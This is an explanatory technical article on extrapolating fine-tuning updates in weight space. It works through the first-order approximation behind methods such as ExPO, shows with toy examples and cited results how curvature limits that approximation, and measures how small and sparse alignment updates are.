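# Linearity of fine-tuning: the first-order approximation behind weight-space extrapolation, and when it fails

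## Fine-tuning updates and the four meanings of "linear"

Fine-tuning trains a neural network that already has a general skill further, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. A large language model, for example, first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and fine-tuning then trains it to answer questions, follow instructions or work through mathematics. Weight-space extrapolation changes the fine-tuned model without more data or training. An engineer subtracts the model's weights (its internal numbers) before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards, then moves the weights further in the direction of that difference.

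Extrapolating a fine-tuning update can work only if whatever the training was improving keeps improving in the direction of the update. Researchers usually expect this because fine-tuning changes a model's weights very little, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance. They call this property linearity, but they use the same word for several other properties of fine-tuning, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

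### Weights, checkpoints and updates

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, arranged in many separate tables, but for most purposes we can write them as a single list, θ. Each possible list is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the list saved at some moment in training.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights from θ0 to θ1. The update is the difference, Δθ = θ1 − θ0, which is a vector in weight space with a direction and a size. It depends only on the two endpoints, so two training runs with the same start and end weights have the same update, even if they take different paths.

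The checkpoint that counts as θ0 depends on the stage of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides a language model's training after pre-training into three kinds of optimisation: supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers that people have written to a set of prompts. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive token of those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 training prompts for this stage of turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

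Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the SFT model and uses comparisons. In the InstructGPT work, labellers ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people preferred. The language model then generated answers of its own, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted its weights towards answers with higher scores. A reward model is only reliable on text resembling what it was trained on, so the objective has a second term that holds the language model near its starting point:

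maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model (usually the SFT model), and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers drawn from π. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. If training moves the split to 80:20, the divergence is about 0.19; at 99:1 it is about 0.64. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons for the penalty, including that it keeps the model within the range where the reward model is valid. The penalty applies to the model's outputs, so it does not directly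 limit how far the weights move.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: the model that maximises the RLHF objective gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, as β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers, which leaves an ordinary loss over pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

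loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training widens the gap between the two log-ratios. β serves the same purpose as the explicit penalty in RLHF.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. Its recipe gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a response that satisfied a checkable instruction, and 0 for anything else. The recipe kept the KL penalty against a reference model.

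### Interpolation and extrapolation

Two checkpoints define a straight line in weight space, and every point on it is a usable set of weights (though the resulting model may be a bad one). With the trained model as origin, the points are

θ1 + αΔθ

where α, the extrapolation coefficient, is the distance past the trained model as a multiple of the update. At α = 0 the formula gives the trained model and at α = −1 the starting model. Values in between are interpolation, a blend of the two. Values above 0 are extrapolation.

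Suppose fine-tuning changes a network's two weights from (1.00, −2.00) to (1.10, −2.04), so the update is (0.10, −0.04). Setting α = −0.5 gives the midpoint between the two models, (1.05, −2.02). Setting α = 0.5 goes past the trained model by half the update, to (1.15, −2.06). Papers that number the starting model 0 and the trained model 1 write 1.5 for this last point, so subtracting 1 from their coefficients gives α.

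### The first-order approximation

Suppose f is a smooth function of one variable. Close to a point x, a first-order Taylor approximation replaces f by a straight line with the same value and the same slope:

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + h · f′(x)

The first term the approximation leaves out is the second-order term, ½h² · f″(x), where f″ measures how fast the slope changes. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, a step of h = 0.1 gives an approximate value of 1.20, and the true value is 1.21. A step of h = 1 gives 3, and the true value is 4. The error is a hundred times larger for a step ten times longer, so the approximation is very accurate for small steps but can quickly become inaccurate as they grow.

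A network has billions of variables, but along a single line the problem is one-dimensional again. Let ω(θ) be a score for how well the model with weights θ meets the training objective. Along the update,

ω(θ1 + αΔθ) ≈ ω(θ1) + α · ∇ω(θ1)·Δθ + ½α² · Δθᵀ H Δθ

The gradient ∇ω lists the slope of the score with respect to each weight. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of Δθ and adding the products gives the slope along the update. H is the matrix of second derivatives, and Δθᵀ H Δθ is the curvature along the update. The first-order approximation drops the curvature term and all higher-order terms.

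In the two-weight network, suppose the score at the trained model is 5.00 and the gradient there is (2, −1). The slope along the update is then 2 × 0.10 + (−1) × (−0.04) = 0.24. If the curvature is −0.4, the full formula is 5.00 + 0.24α − 0.2α². At α = 0.1, the straight line gives 5.024 and the curve gives 5.022, a difference of only 0.002. The curve peaks at α = 0.6 with a score of 5.072, while the line gives 5.144. By α = 1.2, the score on the curve is back to 5.00, while the line gives 5.288.

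The accuracy of the linear approximation depends on the ratio of the slope term to the curvature term. Shortening the update helps, because shrinking Δθ by a factor of ten shrinks the slope term tenfold and the curvature term a hundredfold. But length alone doesn't determine accuracy, since a tiny update in a sharply curved direction can be approximated worse than a large one in a direction with little curvature.

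### Four claims under one name

| Claim | What has to be true | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Objective linearity | The alignment score changes in proportion to α | On one line, along Δθ |
| Function linearity | The network's outputs change in proportion to changes in its weights | In all relevant directions around the starting model |
| Path linearity | The weights change in proportion to the number of training steps | Along the route that training took |
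| Linear mode connectivity | Performance stays good, in proportion to nothing in particular | On the straight segment between two models |

Objective linearity is the claim that extrapolation needs most directly. It concerns a single score in a single direction.

Function linearity is a much stronger condition. If it holds, the network's first-order approximation in the weights, called the linearised model, is a nearly exact substitute for the network. Training is in the lazy regime when the network stays close to its linearised model throughout. The standard theory of this regime is based on the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018.

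Path linearity concerns how steadily the weights change over training. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured it by fitting a straight line to each weight's value against the training step and computing R², the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for. In RLVR, more than 70% of weights had an R² above 0.7, while for SFT on the same base model the values centred around 0.4. An R² of 0.7 is a fairly lenient threshold, since a weight that grows as the square root of time still has an R² of 0.96, even though its growth slows markedly.

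Linear mode connectivity differs from the other three meanings because only the path between the two models has to be straight. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) defined it using the error barrier, which is the highest error anywhere on the segment between two networks minus the average error of the two ends. They treated a barrier under 2% as no barrier. To measure it, they copied a network, trained both copies with the data in different random orders, and tested 30 evenly spaced blends of the two trained networks. When they copied the network at the very start of training, the blends did no better than random guessing for all but the smallest network. The barrier disappeared when they made the copies later, after 3% of training for a small image classifier and after 20% for a larger one.

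The definition suits two models of about equal quality. If a starting model has 30% error and its fine-tuned descendant has 20%, even a steady improvement from one to the other has a "barrier" of 5 points, because the starting model is the worst point on the segment. For such a pair, it makes more sense to test whether the blends perform somewhere between the two models.

### Why one kind of linearity does not give another

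Three toy networks are enough to separate objective, function and path linearity.

In the first example, the output is the product of two weights, w1 × w2, and the objective is to make the output large. Training moves both weights from 1 to 2 at the same constant rate, so the path is straight. The output rises from 1 to 2.25 at the halfway point and 4 at the end. At α = 1, where both weights are 3, the output is 9, while the first-order approximation at the trained model gives 8. A training path can therefore be straight even when the objective is curved along it and the network's outputs are not linear in its weights.

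Now suppose the output is a single weight w, so the function is linear in its weight, and the loss is the squared error (2 − w)², where 2 is the target. Training starts at w = 0 and stops early at w = 1, which reduces the error from 4 to 1. Extrapolating to α = 1 gives w = 2 and an error of 0, but the error rises to 1 at α = 2 and to 4, its value before training, at α = 3. The loss can therefore be strongly curved even when the function is linear. The training steps can also vary in size, because gradient descent takes steps proportional to the slope of the loss. With a step size that halves the remaining gap each time, w goes 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, and the steps keep shrinking. When several weights converge at different speeds, the path also bends.

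If an update to the earlier product w1 × w2 changes only w1, from 1 to 2, and keeps w2 fixed at 1, the output rises in exact proportion to α, however large α is. Objective linearity holds exactly along this update, but the network is still nonlinear, since raising both weights by 1 from (1, 1) gives 4, while a linearised model gives 3. The example also doesn't determine how quickly training moves along the update. With a decaying learning rate, training could cover most of the distance in its first few steps and the rest much more slowly.

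We also can't infer from linear mode connectivity how the error behaves beyond the trained model. In the squared-error example, w = 1 and w = 3 both have an error of 1, and every value between them has a lower error, so the two are linearly connected. But the error grows without limit as w increases past 3.

These are constructed cases. In real networks the properties may well tend to occur together, but one can also occur without the others. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate of an RLVR run tenfold, training became less stable and accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems dropped by roughly 30%, but the weights still moved in nearly straight lines, with R² above 0.7.

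The distinction also changes how to interpret the extrapolated model, θ1 + αΔθ. If path linearity holds, it is roughly the model that more training would have produced, which may be better or worse than θ1. If objective linearity holds, it scores higher than θ1, whether or not more training would have produced it.

### Where the ideas came from

Work on connections between trained networks came before most of the interest in extrapolation. In 2017 and 2018, several groups found that separately trained image classifiers could be joined by paths of nearly constant error. Those paths were curved, and Frankle and colleagues knew of only one earlier example of a straight one. In 2018, Izmailov and colleagues showed that averaging the weights of several checkpoints from one training run could give a good model. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues did the same with several models fine-tuned from one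 ancestor, which they called model soups. This practice grew into model merging, where papers still use the error barrier. *Model Merging* (2026) defines the barrier in terms of loss. A barrier of zero means that the loss along the straight line between two models never rises above the average of their losses.

In a separate line of work, researchers add, subtract or rescale the update itself, which they often call a task vector. For example, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, added the update from one version of a language model to the base model of a different version, which often brought its performance close to that of the different version's own fine-tuned model.

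In April 2024, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) brought extrapolation to alignment with a method called ExPO, short for model extrapolation. The researchers applied it to models trained with DPO and RLHF, using the SFT checkpoint as θ0 and the preference-tuned checkpoint as θ1. They described ExPO as ordinary interpolation with the weight on the trained model allowed to exceed 1. They justified going past 1 by the small size of alignment updates and a first-order approximation of the alignment objective.

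## The first-order argument for extrapolating an update

*Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the ExPO paper, uses simple algebra to derive a formula for the extrapolated model, then a first-order approximation to explain why that model should be better than the trained one.

### The assumed better model

The argument starts with a function Ω(θ), the alignment level, which assigns each set of weights θ a single number that is higher when the model's answers fit human preferences better. Nobody can compute Ω exactly, so training relies on a stand-in, such as ranked answers or reward model scores.

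Zheng and colleagues assumed that a better-aligned model θ2 exists, and that the trained model is a blend of this better model and the starting model:

θ1 = (1 − γ)θ0 + γθ2, with γ between 0 and 1 and Ω(θ0) < Ω(θ1) < Ω(θ2)

The idea of extrapolating an update came from interpolation. Blends of an SFT model and a DPO or RLHF model usually scored between the two. If blending a weak model with a strong one gives a medium one, then perhaps an existing aligned model is the medium one, and we can extrapolate from the SFT model through it to reach the strong one.

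Solving the equation for θ2 gives θ1/γ − (1/γ − 1)θ0. With α = 1/γ − 1, this becomes

θ2 = (1 + α)θ1 − αθ0 = θ1 + αΔθ

Suppose γ = 0.8, meaning that training covered 80% of the distance to the better model. The remaining 20% is a quarter of the distance already covered, so α = 0.25. If training covered only half the distance, α = 1.

The inequality Ω(θ1) < Ω(θ2), which says that θ2 is better than θ1, is still an assumption, and the approximation has to support it. The algebra doesn't support it, because every point past θ1 on the line satisfies the blending equation for some γ, including points where the model produces nonsense.

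### Why the score should keep rising

Near the trained model, the first-order approximation is

Ω(θ1 + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ1) + α∇Ω(θ1)·Δθ

If the slope ∇Ω(θ1)·Δθ is positive, a positive α raises the score. The argument therefore needs an accurate approximation and a positive slope.

Zheng and colleagues relied on small distances to keep the first-order approximation accurate. Alignment algorithms usually include a regularisation term, such as the KL penalty in RLHF, and they assumed this term keeps θ1 close to θ0. The engineer also chooses α, and can keep αΔθ much smaller than θ1.

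To get a positive slope, they assumed that Ω rises steadily from θ0 to θ1 and that training stops before Ω reaches its maximum. They expected training to stop short because the KL penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point, and because the reward signal is sparse, since the model learns about human preferences only through judgments of whole texts. On this view, the update is one long gradient step, and extrapolation extends it slightly.

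The KL penalty is a good reason to expect some room for improvement, even when training has fully converged. Suppose a model has one weight w, which starts at 0, and that the reward is 4w − w² and the penalty is w². Training maximises the difference, 4w − 2w², so it stops at w = 1, where the reward is 3. The reward alone peaks at w = 2. Extrapolating to α = 1 moves the weight there, which raises the reward from 3 to 4 and the penalty from 1 to 4.

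So extrapolation partly reverses the effect of the penalty, which is useful only if the reward model is still reliable at the new point. If it isn't, the reward model's score can rise while Ω falls.

Later papers repeat the argument with slightly different conditions. *EpiCoDe* (2025), which combines extrapolation with a method for choosing output tokens, requires a coefficient far below 1 and argues that the slope is favourable because language models "suffer from insufficient training". In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) repeated the premises about the KL penalty and the steady rise, and used extrapolation to strengthen a model's safety training. They set α to 0.9 because the model then rejected nearly all harmful instructions in their tests.

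Zheng and colleagues required the change to be small compared with the weights, while *EpiCoDe* requires α to be far below 1. Neither condition involves curvature. An α of 0.9, which nearly doubles the update, may meet the first condition but doesn't meet the second.

### Adding the curvature term

Let a be the slope of the score along the update at θ1, and let c be the downward curvature, so that c = −ΔθᵀHΔθ. Including the second-order term, the gain from extrapolating is

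Ω(θ1 + αΔθ) − Ω(θ1) ≈ aα − cα²/2

When a and c are both positive, the gain peaks at α = a/c, where it equals a²/(2c). The gain falls back to zero at α = 2a/c, and beyond that the extrapolated model is worse than the trained one.

With a = 4 and c = 10, the numbers are:

| α | First-order gain | Gain with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
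| 0.8 | 3.20 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 4.00 | −1.00 |

The best coefficient is α = 0.4, where the first-order approximation predicts a gain of 1.6 but the real gain is 0.8. For any positive a and c, the approximation overestimates the gain at the best α by a factor of two, because it predicts a²/c and the real gain is a²/(2c).

The error stays below 10% of the predicted gain only if α is less than a fifth of its best value, which means below 0.08 in this example. At α = 0.08, the real gain is 0.288, about a third of the maximum. The first-order argument is therefore most reliable for steps too short to be very useful. The direction it predicts can still be right for longer steps, but the argument can't be used to choose their length.

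The prediction also depends on where we measure the slope. In the same example, training raised the score by 9, so someone who knew only that might expect another half-update to add 4.5. Extrapolating from the starting model, where the slope is 14, gives a predicted gain of 12 over the trained model. Using the slope at the trained model gives 2, and the real gain is 0.75. All three predictions are linear, but the largest is six times the smallest.

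If Ω were perfectly linear along the update with a positive slope, the score would keep rising as α increased, so there would be no best α. A peak in a search over α therefore shows where linearity has failed. A search can also end before it finds a peak. For seven of the twelve released models that Zheng and colleagues extrapolated, the best α was 0.5, the largest value they tried.

The parabola can fail too. It is symmetrical, so the gain should disappear at twice the best α. Zheng and colleagues reported enough reward-model scores to check this for two DPO models. For the model trained on 20% of the preference data, α = 2.5 beat both 2 and 3, and 2 beat 3. A parabola with that pattern peaks between 2.25 and 2.5, so the gain should last until at least 4.5, but the extrapolated model was already worse than the trained one at α = 4. For the model trained on 40% of the data, 0.5 beat 0.4,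 which implies a gain up to at least 0.9, but the score was below the trained model's at 0.6. Noise in the scores may explain part of this, but the second drop is very abrupt, which suggests that terms beyond the second order become important soon after the peak.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they extrapolated RLVR checkpoints, and they attributed it to errors in the direction. Two checkpoints give an imperfect estimate of how fast each weight is moving, and a larger coefficient amplifies the errors.

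This explanation depends on curvature, because if the objective were linear, even an imperfect direction with a positive slope would raise the score at a constant rate. Suppose the update is the sum of a useful part, with a slope of 4 and no curvature, and an error, with no slope and a downward curvature of 10. If the two parts don't interact, the score along their sum is the curve in the table. A better estimate of the direction would then reduce c and move the peak further out.

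### A gain from training can hide a negative slope

The first-order argument needs a positive slope at θ1. Researchers usually know only that the trained model scores higher than the starting model, which doesn't guarantee a positive slope. If the score is a parabola along the update, the total gain from training is a + c/2, where a is the slope at θ1 and c is the downward curvature. The gain can therefore be positive even when a is negative, if c is large enough.

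If a = −1 and c = 10, training gained −1 + 5 = 4, but the score peaked 90% of the way along the segment and was already falling at the trained model. Extrapolating to α = 0.1 loses 0.15, and extrapolating to α = 0.5 loses 1.75. Moving back slightly to α = −0.1 gains 0.05.

The interpolation experiment that inspired ExPO wouldn't necessarily detect this problem. If the trained model in this example scores 0, the starting model scores −4 and the midpoint scores −0.75. The midpoint's score falls between the other two, which is the pattern Zheng and colleagues saw, but any extrapolation would lower the score.

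When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated between two separately trained models, performance didn't improve, and they suggested that Ω might rise and then fall between them. They expected a steady rise when θ1 had been trained from θ0. Training from θ0 makes a steady rise more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in models trained on mathematics from a common start. They fine-tuned five Qwen base models with SFT, RLVR and a form of distillation in which a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on answers the student writes. They scaled each update, testing nine values of α from −1 to 1. Among runs where training had improved mathematics, they looked for scaled models that beat the trained model both in mathematics and on seven unrelated tasks.

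Those better points were between the starting and trained models for updates from SFT or from imitating an SFT-trained teacher, and beyond the trained model for updates from RLVR or from imitating an RLVR-trained teacher. So an update can raise mathematical accuracy overall and still go too far, as it did in the SFT cases. Xu and colleagues cautioned that the learning rate and the length of training can also move these points. Because their scores measure accuracy, they don't directly show how Ω behaves after preference training.

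### Training can improve at every step and leave a bad direction

Even if the score rises at every training step, it may not rise along the straight segment from θ0 to θ1, because training can follow a curved path through weight space. Extrapolation uses only the difference θ1 − θ0.

Consider a model with two weights and the score

Ω = 2w1 + 5w2 − 4w1w2

Both weights start at 0. Training first raises w1 to 1, and the score rises steadily from 0 to 2. It then raises w2 to 1, and the score rises steadily from 2 to 3. The update is (1, 1), so extrapolation raises both weights together. At α = 0.5, both weights are 1.5 and the score is 1.5, half the trained model's score.

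The last steps of training raised only w2, and raising it further would still have helped. But with w2 at 1, raising w1 further would hurt, and the update contains as much of w1 as of w2. The slope along the whole update is −1 at the trained model, so extrapolating the update makes the model worse.

Some evidence suggests that a curved training path matters less than one might fear. Lucas, Bae and Zhang (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, studied the straight line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights. The training loss usually fell all the way along this line, even though training was highly nonlinear, so a curved path doesn't rule out steady improvement along the straight line between its endpoints. They could reliably break this pattern by encouraging the weights to move far from where they started, which gives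 some support to the emphasis on small updates.

But a loss that falls all the way to the trained model can stop falling there if the model is at a minimum. Those networks had trained to convergence, where the slope of the training loss should be close to zero, so extrapolating past them may not reduce the loss any further.

Steady improvement also doesn't have to be linear. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) proves that, in a simplified deep network, the loss can stay nearly flat early on the segment and fall later. In a network with several layers, the contribution of the weights can shrink much faster than the weights themselves. If three layers multiply together and their starting weights are close to zero, each layer's weights at the halfway point are about half their final size, but their combined effect is only about an eighth of its final size. The bias terms, which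 a network adds to its results, shrink only by half, so they dominate the output early on the segment.

*What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) points out that optimisation choices influence which straight path a researcher observes. How the loss behaves along that path therefore depends partly on those choices, not only on how easy the task is.

Xu and colleagues found an example of this in their distillation runs. They trained a student to imitate an RLVR-trained teacher, starting from the same base model as the teacher. The student's predictions came very close to the teacher's, but its weights moved well away from the straight line between the base model and the teacher, and stayed far from the teacher's weights. Two models can therefore behave almost identically despite having different updates. Extrapolating those updates leads to different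 models, and the first-order argument gives no reason to expect both to be better.

### Small compared with what?

Zheng and colleagues required αΔθ to be much smaller than θ1, but the size of θ1 doesn't appear in the formula for the gain. Curvature removes a fraction cα/(2a) of the first-order gain.

A very small relative change in the weights can still be too large. Suppose a model has one weight, which training moves from 100.00 to 100.01, and the best value is 100.02. If the score is a parabola, the gain over the trained model peaks at α = 1 and disappears at α = 2. At α = 3, the score is back to what it was before training, although the weight has changed by only 0.04% in total.

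Rescaling causes a further problem. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which divide a list of numbers by a measure of its overall size. If a layer of weights feeds directly into one of these, multiplying all its weights by 100 does not change the output, because the normalisation layer divides the factor out (ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero).

We can't tell whether the first-order approximation is accurate from the length of the update relative to the weights, because rescaling the weights can change this ratio without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose a network has two layers of weights, each with a length of 1, and fine-tuning changes only the first, by a distance of 0.5. The total length of the weights is √2, so the update is about 35% as long. If the second layer feeds into a normalisation layer, we can multiply its weights by 100 in both the starting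 and trained models. The update is now only 0.5% as long as the weights, but both models give the same outputs as before, and so does every model on the line through them. The slope, the curvature and the best α are also unchanged.

Networks allow similar rescaling even without normalisation. When two weight matrices act one directly after the other, multiplying the first by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves their combined effect unchanged.

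Measuring how far the outputs move avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues derived the local formula for this. For a small step of size ε in direction g, the average change in the model's predictions is approximately

(ε²/8) · gᵀ𝓘g

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, measures the change. The Fisher information matrix, 𝓘, measures how sensitive the predictions are to changes in the weights. The formula gives a weighted length in which more sensitive directions count more.

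Suppose a model has two weights that don't interact, with sensitivities of 100 and 0.01. Changing the first weight by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.125. Changing the second by 1 gives a divergence of 0.00125, so the predictions change a hundred times less even though the step is ten times as long.

For small updates, the KL divergence depends on the same kind of Fisher-weighted length, so a KL penalty restricts movement in directions that affect the predictions on the training prompts. It barely restricts directions that hardly affect those predictions. Those directions could still matter on other prompts, because the Fisher matrix depends on which prompts we use.

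The relative size of two updates can depend heavily on the prompts used to compare them. On Qwen3-4B, Xu and colleagues found that SFT changed the model's predictions about 2.8 times as much as RLVR did on mathematics, but nearly ten times as much on the unrelated tasks.

A small change in the outputs doesn't guarantee that the first-order approximation is accurate either. The weighted length measures how much the predictions change, while c measures how the slope of Ω changes. Ω could be very sensitive to a few tokens, such as those that determine whether the model refuses a request. Keeping the update small still helps, but we can't say how small it must be without some estimate of a and c.

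### Estimating slope and curvature from three scores

An engineer can estimate both quantities without calculating any derivatives. The starting and trained models already provide scores at α = −1 and α = 0. Adding one more update gives a third model, at α = 1. If S(α) is the measured score, then

a ≈ [S(1) − S(−1)]/2

c ≈ 2S(0) − S(1) − S(−1)

In the earlier example, the scores are −9, 0 and −1. The formulas give a = (−1 + 9)/2 = 4 and c = 0 + 1 + 9 = 10, so the best α is 0.4. This method requires evaluating only one more model. If c is close to zero, the three scores lie nearly on a straight line. If a is negative, the parabola through them is already falling at the trained model.

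The estimate of c is sensitive to noise. If the three scores have independent errors of the same size, the standard error of c is about 2.4 times that of a single score, and the standard error of a is about 0.7 times. For example, if each score is the accuracy on 500 questions, with about half answered correctly, its standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, which gives about 5.5 points for c and 1.6 for a. A real curvature of 5 points would then be hard to distinguish from zero, even though it would matter a great deal if the slope were only 2 points. Asking all three models the same questions usually helps, because some of the errors cancel.

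The formulas are exact only for a parabola. Suppose the gain is −α − 5α² + 3α³. The gains at −1, 0 and 1 are −7, 0 and −3, so the formulas give a = 2, c = 10 and an optimal α of 0.2, with a predicted gain of 0.2. The true slope at the trained model is −1, but the cubic term makes the estimated slope positive. The score at α = 0.2 is actually 0.376 lower than at the trained model. A fourth evaluation at α = 0.2 would reveal the mistake, so it is well worth doing.

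An abrupt drop before α = 1 causes the opposite mistake. Extrapolating the ExPO model trained on 40% of the data improved it at α = 0.5 but made it worse at 0.6. If its score at α = 1 had fallen below even the starting model's, the formulas would have given a negative slope, wrongly implying that no extrapolation would help. Measuring scores closer to the trained model would avoid this. With scores at −h, 0 and h, we divide S(h) − S(−h) by 2h to get a, and divide the expression for c by h². But a smaller h magnifies the noise. At h = 0.2, the same errors in the scores make the error in c 25 times as large as at h = 1.

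Even a very good fit applies only to the range and the score that the engineer tested. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports an experiment with two coding models whose reinforcement learning differed in how strict the checking program was. On the straight line through the two models, the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat from α = −1.5 to α = 0.5. Three scores from that range would suggest almost no slope and no curvature. But as α increased, steadily fewer programs ran out of time or memory and more gave wrong answers. With enough extrapolation, the models' outputs collapsed.

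## How small the changes made by alignment training are

Zheng and colleagues built ExPO on the observation that alignment training changes a model's weights only slightly and adds no new knowledge. The lack of new knowledge would explain the small changes, since a model may need only a slight adjustment to make more use of an ability it already has. Researchers have now measured many updates, and the results depend heavily on the training data and on the definition of "small".

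### Four ways to measure an update

We can estimate the relative norm, which is the length of the update divided by the length of the starting weights, from a training recipe. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RLVR for 320 steps, each with four weight updates, at a learning rate of 0.000001. Their optimiser, AdamW, usually moves each weight by about the learning rate or less per update. Over 1,280 updates, a weight can move about 0.0013 if every update pushes it the same way, but typically only about 0.00004 if the pushes are random and mostly cancel. For a weight of 0.02, that is a change of 0.2% to 6%. The relative norm doesn't measure whether the update goes in a direction that matters, and it depends on how the weights are scaled.

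The share of weights that change is easy to compute, but a tiny change counts as much as a large one. The share also depends on the axes we use. An update of (0.010, 0) changes one of two weights. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same update becomes about (0.007, 0.007), which has the same length but changes both coordinates.

The rank of an update to a matrix (a table of weights) is the number of independent directions the update combines. An update to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix can have a rank of up to 1,000. In a rank-1 update, every row is a multiple of the same pattern. Rank doesn't measure how large the change is in each direction, so an update with one dominant direction and 999 barely detectable ones still has a rank of 1,000.

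The KL divergence compares the outputs of the two models, so rescaling and rotation don't affect it. Its weakness is that it averages over whatever prompts we choose. If a model's answers change drastically on one prompt in a thousand, with a divergence of 5, and not at all on the rest, the average is only 0.005.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared publicly released checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues later applied a stricter rule to a newer set of models, counting a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was exactly the same.

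| Training | Model | Weights unchanged | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Several released models | 6–15% | Tolerance |
| SFT | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.6% | Exact |
| SFT | Qwen3-14B-Base | 18.8% | Exact |
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% | Tolerance |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% | Tolerance |
| RL | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% | Tolerance |
| RL | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% | Tolerance |
| RL | Qwen3-8B, after the SFT above | 69.5% | Exact |
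| RL | Qwen3-14B-Base | 68.3% | Exact |
| RL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, over 3,000 steps | 36.3% | Exact |

SFT changes most of the weights, while DPO and RL usually leave most of them unchanged. The choice of starting checkpoint therefore makes a large difference to extrapolation. ExPO subtracts the SFT model's weights, so its update contains only the sparse changes from the last stage. Subtracting the pre-trained model's weights instead would also include the dense changes from SFT.

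How sparse an update is seems to depend more on the training data than on the algorithm. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a model on its own correct answers, about 91% of the weights stayed the same. When they applied DPO to a model without first running SFT on similar data, only about 7% stayed the same. They concluded that updates are sparse mainly because the model was already likely to produce the training text. We therefore can't assume that a DPO update is sparse without knowing where its preference data came from.

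The KL penalty had much less effect. GRPO training left 69.8% of a model's weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. (GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores several answers to each prompt against one another.) This weakens one premise of the first-order argument, that the penalty keeps θ1 close to θ0. The updates may still be small, but the penalty doesn't seem to be the main reason.

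Zhu and colleagues derived a bound that helps to explain how loosely the penalty restricts the weights. If one small training step changes the outputs by a KL divergence of at most K, then the length of the step is at most about

√(2K/μ)

where μ is the sensitivity of the outputs in the least sensitive direction that the step uses. With K = 0.01, the limit is 0.14 if μ = 1, but 14 if μ = 0.0001. The bound also applies to a single step, and a hundred steps in the same direction can go a hundred times as far.

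### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps 8 significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2, it can represent 128 evenly spaced values, about 0.0078 apart. If training adds 0.003 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1, because the change is less than half the spacing, or 0.0039. Adding 0.005 gives about 1.0078. The 0.0039 threshold is about 0.4% of a weight just above 1 and 0.2% of a weight just below 2. The spacing doubles at each power of two, so the same percentage range applies to weights of any ordinary size.

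In Zhu and colleagues' recipe, each update moves a weight by about 0.000001. If the software rounds the weight after every update, a weight of 0.02 changes only when a single update exceeds about 0.00006, sixty times that amount. The weight therefore never moves, even if all 1,280 updates push it in the same direction. With this rounding, only weights smaller than about 0.0005 can change.

If the software keeps a more precise copy of the weights and rounds only when it saves the model, a saved weight changes only if its net movement is large enough to survive rounding. A steady drift of 0.0013 is large enough, but a random drift of 0.00004 is not. A weight can therefore look untouched even though training adjusted it at every step, because the adjustments mostly cancelled out.

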